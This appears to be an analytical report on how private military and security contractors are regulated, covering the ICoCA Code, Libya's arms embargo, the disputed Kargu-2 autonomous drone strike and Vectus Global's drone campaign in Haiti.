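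In the year to October 2025, ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies and rejected nine others because they concerned different kinds of organisation. It had seven active compliance concerns and terminated no memberships. Nine complaints is very few for 177 companies that work in 106 countries and territories. Members may behave well, which is plausible for companies that volunteer for audits, but it is equally possible that people who live near a guarded mine or pipeline have never heard of ICoCA. The complaint figures are consistent with both explanations. ICoCA seems aware of the second, because in August 2025 it started an EU-funded project with civil society groups in six countries to document abuses linked to companies' use of private security.

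### Force, weapons and drones

The Code's rules on force are written for guards. Staff must take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and any force they use must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. They may fire at people only in defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Every company must agree its rules on force with the client, train staff on each type of weapon they carry, and write a report whenever anyone fires a weapon outside training. Swissinfo's *Security firms sign code of conduct* reported at the launch that Andrew Clapham, a human rights professor in Geneva, had concluded that the Code bars employees from joining offensive military operations. A company that hunts gang members with drones, as Vectus Global has been accused of doing in Haiti, would find it very hard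 to comply.

The Code does not mention drones, autonomy or AI. It does list "operating and maintaining weapons systems" among the services it covers, so it would bind a member that flew armed drones for a client. Which of its rules on force applies depends on the weapon. A watchtower machine gun that a guard fires by remote control is still a firearm, so the strict rule on shooting at people applies to the guard. A quadcopter that drops a grenade is not a firearm, so only the general rule on necessary and proportionate force applies. The two rules would often lead to the same result, but the general one gives a company's lawyers more room to argue.

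The Code is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because, like the Montreux Document, it regulates what people do. Companies must require their staff to avoid force and to keep within the limits. If software selects the target, no member of staff judges at the moment of the strike whether the threat is imminent. The better reading seems to be that whoever launched the weapon used force at launch, before any threat existed, and so broke the rule on necessity. But the text leaves a company free to propose another reading, for example that a drone that attacks only people who climb a fence does the same job as a guard, only faster.

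The rules on weapons mainly concern lawful possession and storage. Companies must hold the necessary permits, avoid illegal weapons and illegal transfers, store weapons securely, record who received each one and when, account for all ammunition and dispose of it verifiably. They may not alter a weapon in a way that breaks national or international law. This ban does not stop a company from adding targeting software to a weapon where no law covers such software.

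ICoCA's *Guidance for Private Security Companies on the Management of Weapons* (2025), which it produced with the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre, adds that companies should check every weapon against the ledger daily, count all weapons and ammunition weekly, and keep records of weapon repairs and modifications for at least 20 years. The main aim is to prevent diversion. On paper, the guidance goes further on diversion and records than the draft UN instrument does.

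The guidance defines weapons as portable or vehicle-mounted devices for deterring and, as a last resort, neutralising threats to people and property. A small armed drone could probably count as portable, but a weapon meant to seek out enemies does not fit this defensive purpose. A footnote on weapons-related equipment is a more promising basis for covering such weapons, because it includes aiming devices, "guidance components" and platforms. A company that took the footnote seriously would log a terminal-guidance module as it logs a rifle sight. But the guidance does not cover the use of force, its main text never mentions drones or AI, and its advice on modifications concerns details such as serial numbers, calibres and firing modes.

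ICoCA has noticed the gap, and its strategic plan for 2024 to 2030 aims to write standards for new technology into the Code. It published a toolkit on responsible technology with the foundation ICT4Peace, and in March 2025 it held a workshop on surveillance tools, drones and AI. The workshop's main findings concerned regulation, data privacy and guards' jobs, which are problems for companies that fly surveillance drones rather than armed ones. A report for ICoCA by students at the Geneva Graduate Institute went further, recommending that the Code cover drones and AI and include technology companies that test weapons in war zones while supplying one of the parties. At the end of 2025 ICoCA was still only considering a revision. The theme of its first newsletter of 2026, reproduced in Backer (2026), *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026*, was technology and the future of private security.

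The students' second proposal would matter for developers who supply targeting software. The Code defines a company broadly enough to include a one-person business, so a freelance drone pilot could in principle apply. But a programmer who sells a guidance module and never operates a weapon does not clearly provide a security service, so they may fall outside the Code.

### Why companies join

The pressure to accept audits comes from clients, who can make membership a condition of a contract. Few companies would pay for audits out of conviction alone. Security companies compete for a fairly small number of large buyers in dangerous places, and one that fails to qualify loses the work.

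Governments were the first to use this power. In 2012, UN guidelines made adherence to the Code a condition for any company that UN bodies hire as armed guards. In August 2013, the US State Department said it expected to require ICoCA membership from bidders for the next round of contracts to protect American diplomats, the kind of work that Blackwater was doing at Nisour Square. Switzerland went beyond procurement and passed a law on security services abroad, after a public outcry over the British company Aegis Defence Services, which was working in Iraq and Afghanistan and had set up its headquarters in Basel in 2010. According to ICoCA's *Switzerland* (2024), an interview with the Swiss ambassador Simon Geissbühler, the law requires Swiss security companies in complex environments, such as war zones, to be ICoCA members.

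ICoCA's *Certification* names the Swiss, British and American governments, the tobacco company Philip Morris International, the agrochemical company Syngenta and the bank ABN Amro among clients that use membership or certification as "required or preferred criteria". A company without a certificate cannot win a contract that requires one, but it may still win with a lower price if the client only prefers certification. ICoCA reported from Egypt in 2025 that problems are serious where buyers put cost before quality.

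Membership gives a government evidence of a company's procedures and somewhere to complain, but under the Montreux Document the government still has to supervise the contract. Geissbühler therefore goes too far in arguing that governments can reliably meet their international obligations by hiring member companies.

Client pressure seems to explain where membership has grown. More member companies are based in Iraq than in any other country, and more work there too. Most of Iraq's larger security companies now belong. For two decades Iraq has had many embassies, oil companies and aid agencies, the clients most likely to ask for a certificate, while Wagner never had a comparable group of clients asking for one.

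### The contractors at the Gaza aid sites

The Code was written for contractors like those in Gaza in 2025, who carried rifles and guarded fixed sites, so it should have been at its strongest there. That January, UG Solutions, a North Carolina company founded in 2023, was recruiting nearly 100 veterans of American special forces to help run a checkpoint during a truce. It offered at least $1,100 a day, according to Reuters' *Gaza checkpoint to be staffed by American contractors* (2025). From May it provided armed security for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American- and Israeli-backed organisation that handed out food at a few sites in zones under Israeli military control. The foundation's lead contractor was Safe Reach Solutions, a Wyoming company founded by a former CIA employee.

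Hundreds of Palestinians died while trying to reach the food. The United Nations attributed most of these deaths to the Israeli army, which had troops near the sites. In July, contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues had also used live ammunition, stun grenades and pepper spray there. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Whistleblowers say US contractors at aid distribution sites in Gaza are firing* reproduces part of the report. One contractor supplied videos with the sound of gunfire, but the Associated Press could not verify the accounts, and journalists had no access to the sites. Safe Reach Solutions replied that nobody had been seriously injured at the sites and that, in scattered incidents, guards had fired into the ground and away from civilians to get their attention.

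Even on the company's own account, the Code would have covered this practice. Shots into the ground may not count as the use of firearms "against persons", but under the Code guards must take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and each shot requires a written incident report. Those reports would have gone to the client, which was the foundation itself, and to the authorities only as far as the law required.

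Public reporting on the operation does not establish whether either company belonged to ICoCA, which had no authority over non-members. ICoCA expelled nobody that year, so a company that did belong would have remained a member at least until the end of October. ICoCA's annual report spans almost the whole period of the operation but has no section on it. Other organisations criticised the operation. In June the International Commission of Jurists (2025) published a letter warning the foundation and both companies that they risked criminal and civil liability if they continued. PNGO (2025), a network of Palestinian civil society groups, argued that the whole model contradicted the Montreux Document.

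None of this stopped the work. Wyoming dissolved Safe Reach Solutions on 7 October, but only because the company had no registered agent on file. The company told The Intercept (2025) that this was a clerical error and that it would keep working in Gaza after the ceasefire. The foundation closed soon afterwards. The Jerusalem Post reported that by 2026 UG Solutions was recruiting Arabic speakers with combat experience and was in talks about a new role in Gaza.

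Client pressure failed here because the clients that usually apply it were absent. UN agencies, which have a rule on armed guards, refused to take part in the foundation's scheme. The United States had more influence. It was a founding supporter of the Code, sat on ICoCA's board and, from June 2025, funded the foundation with a $30 million grant. The grant was an obvious place to require ICoCA membership, as the State Department had planned to do for its own guards.

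### Whether voluntary rules can reach the worst companies

The best argument for the Code is that it does not depend on finding a willing state. Under Montreux a victim depends on three governments, any of which may be weak, hostile or uninterested. The Code binds a member company wherever it works. Members have their headquarters in 56 countries, and the companies that joined in 2025 included some from Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where no government could run a proper licensing system. Others came from the United Arab Emirates, which had not endorsed the Montreux Document by early 2024. *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* makes a similar case for rules that states, companies and civil society draw up together, because they fill some of the gaps in ordinary regulation.

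Mosidze writes that the Code and the Montreux Document have had limited impact because they treat companies mainly as recipients of weapons rather than suppliers, and because neither has effective enforcement. The first criticism is a little unfair to the Code, which bans illegal weapons transfers and requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that others do not use their goods and services to violate the laws of war. A member that passed drones to a militia would break both rules. The criticism about enforcement is much harder to answer, since ICoCA depends on companies' own reports, has a small secretariat and has no penalty harsher than expulsion.

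A more serious objection is that the companies most likely to commit abuses have the least reason to join. Wagner's clients, for example, were governments that wanted fighters without scrutiny. Defenders of the Code reply that it was never meant for such companies, and that raising standards among ordinary guards is worthwhile because there are so many of them. Their reply is reasonable, but in making it they concede that the Code can do little about companies that sell combat, including combat with drones.

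When ICoCA expels a company, the people near its sites lose what protection the Code gave them, because the company no longer has to report, accept visits or answer complaints through ICoCA. This may be a good reason to keep a company in and press it to improve, and it could explain why ICoCA terminated no memberships in 2025. The threat of expulsion still works on a company whose main clients require membership, since it would lose their contracts.

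A state can close part of this gap by making membership compulsory, as Switzerland has done. A Swiss company that left ICoCA or lost its membership would be breaking Swiss law, and the government could act against it. But a company can register in another country, and the home states of the largest companies have not followed Switzerland's example. ICoCA also hopes the EU's directive on corporate due diligence will help. The directive requires big companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including security guards, but the EU has since postponed and narrowed it. Neither law would apply to a company whose only client is a government at war.

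## Libya, 2019 to 2021: foreign contractors and a disputed autonomous drone attack

The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct depend on states or companies being willing to follow them, but a UN Security Council arms embargo binds every state. The Council imposed one on Libya in February 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. Under it, states may not supply weapons, military training or mercenaries to Libya, and must stop their nationals from doing so.

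By 2019 two rival authorities were fighting over Libya. The UN recognised the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which relied on a loose collection of militias. Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled the east, attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. The United Arab Emirates, Russia, Jordan and Egypt helped Haftar, while Turkey helped the government. The UN arms embargo covered the weapons they all sent, including those for the recognised government.

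A small Panel of Experts investigates violations for the Council. Its members Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* that the embargo was "totally ineffective", a phrase UN News used in the headline of *Libya arms embargo ‘totally ineffective’* (2021). The 548-page report traces ships, cargo planes and shell companies in great detail, but most readers know it for two sentences about a small Turkish drone.

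### Project Opus

On or about 14 April 2019, ten days after the attack on Tripoli began, Blackwater founder Erik Prince met Haftar in Cairo and offered him a private military operation. The panel's account comes from two confidential sources, one who was at the meeting and one who knew of it. The plan, called Project Opus, would have given Haftar attack helicopters, surveillance aircraft, armed drones, a cyber unit, fast boats to stop ships bound for the government's ports, and a team to find targets. Vittori's *Mercenaries and Money Laundering in Libya* puts the price at $80 million.

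The planners' slides also listed people to capture or kill. One name was marked DNT, for "do not terminate". Because the list included two people known to live outside Libya, the panel thinks the planners drew it up themselves as an example.

Three companies in the United Arab Emirates handled the planning and the money. According to the panel, Christiaan Durrant, a former Australian air force officer, and Amanda Perry, a British citizen, controlled them. Steven Lodge, a South African helicopter specialist, led the team on the ground.

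The plan depended on surplus military helicopters that Jordan was auctioning. Durrant gave a senior Jordanian officer a false name and assured him that the operation had clearance "from everywhere". The officer asked his superiors, and on 18 June 2019 Jordan suspended the auction. Within days the team bought six other helicopters for roughly $13 million. Lorries took them from South Africa to Botswana, and cargo planes flew them on to Benghazi, Haftar's base. The freight papers for three of the four flights listed a recipient in Jordan, but the crews' logbooks recorded the real destination.

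Three more aircraft came from companies that the panel says Prince controlled. The aircraft set off before the buyers had paid or made the usual checks, and the panel concluded that nobody but Prince could have arranged the sales so fast. It therefore found that he had at least helped others to evade the embargo. The panel did not publish an order or contract with his signature, so this is an inference, but the record of the sales supports it well. The panel also found it odd that Durrant and Lodge denied Prince's involvement before anyone had asked them about him. This is weaker evidence because, as Lodge pointed out, newspapers had already named Prince.

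The operation lasted a few days. Haftar was unimpressed with the replacement aircraft and threatened the managers. On 29 June Lodge put 20 men into two inflatable boats, which the planners had meant for raids on ships, and set out for Malta, 350 nautical miles away. They had to abandon one boat on the way. The targeting team stayed behind, and one of the surveillance planes remained available to Haftar's forces until at least December 2020. In April and May 2020 some of the same men returned to find and destroy high-value targets with Emirati equipment. They gave up because Turkish air defences around Tripoli would have made a helicopter raid nearly suicidal.

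The armed drones seem to have existed only in the plan. *Blueprint for a raid*, The Nation Thailand's reprint of a Washington Post article, describes a team member's progress report on the operation. The panel obtained such a report from 18 June 2019, according to which a drone team was about to join the others in Benghazi. The report doesn't record any drones arriving, and Lodge said his team had none.

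Those involved denied breaking the embargo, but their explanations changed. They first said the helicopters were for a geological survey of Jordan, a claim based on a document that the panel found to be counterfeit. They then said the helicopters were for an oil and gas project in Libya, and finally for a logistics base that the companies were setting up at their own risk. Durrant said the slides belonged to other groups and that Prince was a friend who had nothing to do with the operation. Perry said she had only provided corporate services. Lodge wrote that he had evacuated his team because unidentified military men were pressing him to use the helicopters illegally. Prince did not answer the panel's letters. His lawyer said he had "no involvement in any alleged military operation in Libya", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump ally Erik Prince violated Libya arms embargo*.

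The Associated Press reported the panel's findings against Prince in February 2021, in an article that the South China Morning Post carried. The Security Council did not add him or the others the panel named over Opus to its sanctions list. Prince stayed in the business, and his later company, Vectus Global, flew armed drones in Haiti.

### Wagner and the Russian state

Wagner, which the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed, was much more useful to Haftar. Its technicians arrived in October 2018 to inspect and repair his tanks and guns. During 2019 and 2020 it had an estimated 800 to 1,200 men in Libya, who served as snipers, directed artillery fire and air strikes, and provided electronic countermeasures. By mid-2020 it had about 2,000 men there, and they were operating MiG-29 and Su-24 combat aircraft and Pantsir air defence systems that the Russian state had delivered.

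The panel lists no armed drones among Wagner's equipment. In April 2019 Haftar's side asked for access to Russian surveillance drones, and the Russians refused. Haftar's armed drones were Chinese-made Wing Loong IIs from the United Arab Emirates. So although Wagner could operate fighter jets, it had only the weapons that a state chose to give it.

The Kremlin denied any connection to Wagner, according to Security Council Report (2021), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, but there is strong evidence of one. In November 2018 Prigozhin sat at the main table when Haftar met the Russian defence minister in Moscow. Russian officials said he was there as the caterer. In 2020 Russian military cargo planes made at least 505 flights from Syria to eastern Libya, and the panel judged that Wagner could not mount or supply a large deployment without outside help of this kind.

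According to Wagner's leaked internal reports, many of which the panel checked against other sources, Russia's defence ministry refused Haftar official military support in April 2019, while Wagner's men were already in the country. Wagner's staff complained that Haftar restricted what they could learn and sometimes misled them on purpose. A court applying the test from the contra case would have to ask who directed particular operations, and the reports leave that open to dispute. Under the embargo, every landing by a Russian military aircraft was a Russian violation, whoever commanded the men on the ground.

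The Montreux Document relies on states to regulate military contractors, but no state was both able and willing to regulate Wagner in Libya. Wagner's client was a rebel commander, so there was no contracting state. The territorial state was the government that Wagner was fighting. Russian law did not recognise private military companies, so Moscow had no licence to withdraw. Russia treats mercenary work as a crime, but it took no action against Wagner. The Code of Conduct did not apply either, because Wagner never joined.

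Even companies that looked respectable broke the embargo. RSB Group, another Russian company, was a registered UN supplier and had lawfully cleared mines near Benghazi, but in late 2019 about 15 of its technicians were working on Haftar's combat aircraft. Black Shield, an Emirati company, recruited 611 Sudanese men under false pretences and sent 276 of them to Libya without telling them where they were going. They were ordered to guard oil installations for Haftar, but they protested and left the country six days later. The panel found it more likely than not that the Turkish company SADAT was training fighters for the government, which SADAT denied.

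Individual governments and the European Union imposed sanctions on Wagner. The EU sanctioned Prigozhin over Libya in October 2020 and Wagner in December 2021, and the EU's General Court rejected Prigozhin's appeal in 2022. The United States declared Wagner a transnational criminal organisation in January 2023. These measures froze assets and made it riskier to do business with the company, but they did not force it out of Libya. The ceasefire of October 2020 had called for foreign fighters to leave within 90 days, but the UN panel of experts saw no sign that Wagner was withdrawing. Wagner's first fighters were arriving in Mali around the time of the EU's 2021 decision.

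Wagner lost its independence because of a quarrel in Russia, where Prigozhin led a mutiny in June 2023. He died in a plane crash that August. The day before the crash, Russia's deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov had flown to Benghazi to see Haftar. The ministry then moved much of Wagner's African business into Africa Corps, a new force under its own command, which took over in Mali in June 2025. The change was slower in the Central African Republic, where Wagner kept its name and much of its influence.

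Africa Corps inherited Wagner's bases in Libya, and Russia has used them to supply its operations further south. Because Africa Corps belongs to the defence ministry, its conduct counts as Russia's own without proof of effective control. But rules for private companies no longer apply to it, and few courts or governments can hold Russia accountable.

### The Kargu-2

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition that one person can carry. Turkey sent it to Libya as part of a much larger intervention. From late 2019 Turkish frigates, air defence systems, jammers, armed Bayraktar drones and military advisers helped the Tripoli government break Haftar's control of the air. The government went on the offensive in March 2020, and by early June Haftar's forces had retreated from the outskirts of the capital.

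In paragraph 63, Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. They added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which they called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

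These sentences do not show that a Kargu-2 chose a person and killed him without human help. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted drone carried out any particular strike. "Remotely engaged" would normally mean that someone was at the controls. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, not what it did on a given day. The panel named no victim, place or date. The phrase "significant casualties" appears in the next paragraph, but it refers to air defence systems.

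The sourcing is also thin by the panel's own standards. A footnote to the whole section lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, studies by outside analysts and social media commentary, and a one-page annex covers the weapon. The panel did not say which of these supported the claim about autonomy. It was firmer about Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya, which it established on 27 May 2020 and listed in its table of embargo violations. It is unclear whether Libyan fighters or Turkish personnel launched the weapon.

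The passage drew little attention until late May 2021, more than two months after publication. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the attack would be the first known case of its kind "if confirmed". It said it was unclear whether anyone had died, though it thought the experts implied so. News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, an archived New York Times article, notes that the UN declined to comment. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* noted that the panel had given no details of deaths. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots went further in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, which treated the use of autonomous weapons as established.

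STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied it in an interview that June. He said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, and that it used its autonomy to navigate and tell people, animals and vehicles apart. But STM had promoted the Kargu as a weapon with autonomous and manual modes that used machine learning to select and engage targets, and an earlier chief executive had said it had facial recognition. A company has reason to exaggerate autonomy in a brochure and to play it down after a UN report, so neither account is conclusive.

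Both accounts could be true of the same drone. If the operator marked a vehicle on a screen and the drone followed it after losing its link, that was terminal guidance. If the operator sent it to an area and it attacked whatever its software recognised as a target, it was an autonomous weapon. The panel's word "find" suggests an autonomous weapon, while Güleryüz's mention of a button suggests terminal guidance. An investigator with the wreckage might not be able to tell which mode the operator had used. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the same point about verification in general and warns that this difficulty could frustrate any rule that depends on how autonomous a weapon is.

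Researchers disagreed about how much had changed. Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drone warfare, thought it quite possible that an autonomous weapon had attacked people. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought only the panel's label was new, because armies had been using loitering munitions for years. Franke's view seems closer to the evidence. The passage has nevertheless become a standard example, and the Red Cross now uses it to teach law in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. No public flight log, video or witness account shows who or what chose the targets.

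The same panel report lists a clearer example of an autonomous weapon, which got almost no attention. Its table of weapons for the government's side includes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for and attacks radars. The panel identified it on 6 April 2020 and did not name a supplier. If the identification is right, someone sent Libya a weapon designed to select its own targets, though the table records a transfer, not an attack. The Harpy targets radars, but an attack could also kill their crews.

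The deadliest drone attack the panel examined used older technology. On 4 January 2020 a missile killed about 30 cadets at the military academy in Tripoli. Libyan investigators blamed a drone and identified the fragments as parts of a laser-guided Chinese missile. The panel found that the strike almost certainly violated the laws of war.

### What the panel could find out and what it could stop

Libya is a good test of embargoes because the rule was clear and the investigators were capable. The panel followed ships that switched off their tracking signals near the Libyan coast, then confirmed their port calls with fuel receipts and crew testimony. It compared photographs to show that a plane in Benghazi was the one the Opus companies had bought. It also gave the people it accused a chance to reply, and printed some of their answers in full alongside its objections.

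The panel could not compel anyone to answer, and it visited Libya only once in the period, partly because of the pandemic. The United Arab Emirates did not respond to its questions about Opus, and Turkey and Jordan gave it little or nothing on arms supplies. These limits mattered most for the Kargu-2. Investigators can trace a plane through its serial number, registration and owner, but to learn how a drone chose its target, the panel would have needed access to the operator, the flight data or the software. Turkey was the most likely source of all three.

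Some governments did act on violations, with mixed results. Jordan stopped the original Opus plan by refusing to sell. Italy seized a ship that had carried Turkish armour to Tripoli and arrested its captain. In September 2020 the EU sanctioned three transport companies, including one linked to that ship. The EU's naval mission stopped a tanker taking jet fuel to Benghazi, but in June three Turkish frigates had kept it from inspecting a cargo ship bound for Misrata. After Kazakhstan suspended the permits of airlines flying to Haftar's territory, so few commercial cargo planes were left that the United Arab Emirates had to use its own military transports. The airlift became more expensive and more visible, but it continued.

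The Security Council did much less. Its sanctions committee decides by consensus, and Russia, a permanent member of the Council, was breaking the embargo. In November 2020 Russia blocked sanctions on a militia, then allied with Haftar, that had left mass graves in the town of Tarhuna. In October 2021 the committee imposed sanctions on Osama al-Kuni Ibrahim, who had no powerful state protecting him, after the panel reported torture at the migrant detention centre he ran. It did not impose sanctions on any of the arms suppliers or military contractors the panel had named.

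Earlier and later findings are mostly consistent with this account. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, de Alburquerque Bacardit and colleagues, 2019) had already documented Emirati and Turkish armed drones on the two sides, and deliveries grew after that. In 2022 the panel found that states were still violating the embargo. It also had stronger evidence against Wagner from a tablet computer that a fighter had left behind, which held the positions of 35 unmarked anti-personnel mines near Tripoli. The Council kept both the embargo and the panel, which submitted another final report with its *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024).

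Turkey's defenders reply that an embargo which treats a recognised government and its attacker alike helps whichever side has already armed itself, and in 2019 that was Haftar. The panel described Turkish technology as decisive in his defeat around Tripoli, which supports part of this argument. But Turkey's intervention brought in at least 4,000 Syrian fighters, some of them children, and Russia responded by sending fighter jets. The war then settled into a new stalemate in central Libya.

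The panel's most practical proposal was to penalise aircraft as well as the companies that fly them. One Ilyushin cargo plane had passed through three operators and three national registers in 18 months, so sanctions on any one operator would have achieved little. The panel wanted states to remove such planes from their registers, refuse them landing rights or freeze them as assets. These measures could ground a cargo plane but would do little to stop a Kargu-2, which fits in a backpack and needs no runway.

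## Haiti, 2025 to 2026: a private company in an armed drone campaign

Haiti's recognised government hired Erik Prince's company, Vectus Global, and armed drones have been killing people in the country since 1 March 2025. In Libya, according to the UN panel, Prince offered a private military operation to a rebel commander, but the armed drones in that plan seem never to have arrived. Haiti, like Libya, is under a Security Council arms embargo, but Haiti's targets the gangs and allows for forces under the government's command.

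The government was weak when it hired Erik Prince. Haiti had had no elected president since the murder of Jovenel Moïse in 2021, and Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé shared power with a transitional council until February 2026. Gangs controlled about 90 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and violence killed nearly 6,000 people in 2025, according to UN figures in IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). A Kenyan-led mission with UN backing never reached more than about 40 percent of its planned 2,500 troops. It withdrew early in 2026 and a larger Gang Suppression Force replaced it, according to Morland's Reuters report *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm* (2026).

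### The task force and its contractor

In 2025 Fils-Aimé set up a special unit, known as the Task Force, which combines Haitian police officers with private contractors and sits outside the normal oversight of the National Police. A New York Times investigation revealed Prince's part in it that May. The government had secretly hired him months earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of the investigation, *Haiti enlists Blackwater founder Erik Prince to fight gang scourge* (2025). A Haitian human rights activist estimated that the drones had already killed 200 to 300 people.

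In June 2025 Small Wars Journal described a plan to recruit up to 150 foreign fighters, including Haitian Americans with US training, and to send helicopters and weapons. IntelliNews later reported that Vectus had nearly 200 staff in Haiti under a one-year contract. Vectus was still fighting in December 2026, so the government has presumably renewed the contract or signed another. International Intrigue's *What is Erik Prince doing in Haiti?* reports that Prince wants to remain for at least ten years and to help set up a tax collection system, whose revenue would presumably also pay his fees.

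Accounts differ on who flies the drones. The UN office in Haiti, BINUH, attributes the attacks to the Task Force, with support from Vectus. The Associated Press writes that Haitian security forces and private contractors both operate the drones. Daniele Raineri's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (Il Post, 2026), reported from Port-au-Prince, attributes the bombing to the foreign contractors. Two Haitian police officers died when an explosive drone went off by accident at a police base in August 2025, so the police at least handle the weapons.

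Who operates the drones matters legally, because a contractor who steers one into a person has killed someone, while a contractor who trains police pilots is selling a service. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the international community has received no information about the unit's mandate or composition.

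Even less is known about who chooses the targets. In *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, a CNN report by Paton Walsh and Hu (2026), Prince dismissed the American "obsession" with killing leaders and said that wars are won by removing large numbers of enemy fighters. This suggests that ordinary gang members are targets too. CNN also saw a video of a small drone flying into what looked like a rooftop water tank, after which the building caught fire. A Task Force source said the building was a factory for Molotov cocktails, but CNN cited no other source for this.

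All the evidence indicates that people pilot these drones. Il Post identifies them as FPV drones, and Reuters (2026) describes controllers who follow suspects on live video as the drones move between buildings and vehicles. Human piloting is the first of the five steps of autonomy, and none of these reports mentions terminal guidance or software that selects targets. The case therefore involves private lethal force, but not yet autonomy. The Task Force also has little need for autonomy, because the gangs have responded with underground shelters, fortified buildings and human shields, and none of the reports mentions jamming.

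### How many people the drones have killed

Human Rights Watch published the most widely quoted count in March 2026. It found that drones had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group. Another 738 people were injured, at least 49 of them apparently not gang members. The deadliest operation killed 57 people. Operations also became more frequent, with 57 from November to late January, compared with 29 in the previous three months.

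The total of 1,243 is based on reports from other organisations working in Haiti, according to a map caption by Human Rights Watch (2026). The group's researchers also interviewed doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders. They analysed seven videos of armed quadcopters and traced four of them to Port-au-Prince, according to The Pioneer's *Human Rights Watch details deaths by drone attacks in Haiti*. The interviews and videos are good evidence about particular strikes, but they can't confirm the total.

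United Nations bodies have published several figures of their own. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* quotes most of them at length. Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, relayed the earliest, and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, gives the latest.

| Count | Period | Weapons | Victims apparently outside any gang |
|---|---|---|---|
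| UN figures relayed by Global Initiative | 1 March to 20 September 2025 | Drones | 20 killed, 28 injured |
| Human Rights Watch | 1 March 2025 to 21 January 2026 | Drones | 60 killed, 49 injured |
| UN human rights office | 1 March 2025 to 15 January 2026 | Drones and helicopter gunfire | 60 killed, 49 injured |
| BINUH | January to March 2026 | Drones | 69 killed or injured |
| BINUH | July to September 2026 | Drones | At least 4 killed, 10 injured |

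Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office both report 60 dead and 49 injured. They probably drew on the same underlying reports, so the match may not be independent confirmation. They differ on how many of the dead were children, with the UN office counting 13 and Human Rights Watch 17. BINUH gives 69 as the number of victims for the whole quarter, but Small Wars Journal's analysis treats that figure as the toll of a single strike on a gang leader's home.

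All the counts depend on somebody deciding who belonged to a gang. In the Human Rights Watch figures, about one in twenty of the dead did not belong to one, which would make the drones fairly accurate for explosives used in crowded streets. But UNICEF estimates that minors make up 30 to 50 percent of gang members. If the drones had killed minors in proportion to their share of gang members, several hundred of the dead would have been under 18, far more than the 17 children counted. The strikes may have hit mostly adults, or the people who reported the deaths may have recorded many teenagers as gang members. Gangs also recruit teenagers by force, and BINUH reported that fighting with security forces in the commune of Gressier in August 2026 killed at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 recruited this way.

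Sources disagree on the death toll of even the best-known strike. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood of the capital, where a gang was about to give presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026). The UN human rights office wrote of four children who were playing in the street near a party that gang members were attending. Global Initiative reported 15 dead civilians, eight of them children, and dated the strike three days later. IntelliNews reported nine dead, including three children. This strike drew journalists and aid workers, so the record for lesser-known strikes is probably worse.

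Raineri's article suggests a far higher toll among civilians. Relatives of the dead and gang members told him that the contractors had killed hundreds of civilians. Relatives may know about their own dead but not about deaths across the city, and gang members have a reason to describe their comrades as civilians. But BINUH found that 24 percent of the people killed or injured in security operations in early 2026 had no link to a gang. That would be roughly 400 people in three months, including victims of police gunfire as well as drones. Hundreds of civilian deaths is therefore plausible for all security operations combined, but the published figures do not support that total for drones alone.

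Raineri's estimate that each drone killed almost nine people on average, compared with about one in Ukraine, is probably much too high. It counts each of the 141 operations as a single drone, but CNN reported more than 2,000 strikes between March 2025 and the autumn of 2026, so an operation must often have involved many drones. Raineri suggests that Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods may explain the difference from Ukraine.

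Nobody has published a total for drone deaths since January 2026. The UN's later figures combine casualties from drones and police gunfire. Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026) reports at least 514 people killed and 235 injured in security operations from July to September. More than 16 percent of those victims, about 120 people, had no link to a gang. Il Post found that the drone strikes had slowed by December because gangs had left some of the central districts that the drones hit most often. Salvadoran troops, who arrived in late October, brought their own explosive drones, so future counts will have to separate two campaigns.

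### Which rules reached the company

Haiti's 1987 constitution recognises two armed bodies, the army and the police, and forbids any other. The government could argue that the Task Force is part of the police because police officers serve in it, but then the normal oversight of police ought to apply. The constitution also abolished the death penalty, so no Haitian court could have sentenced these people to death.

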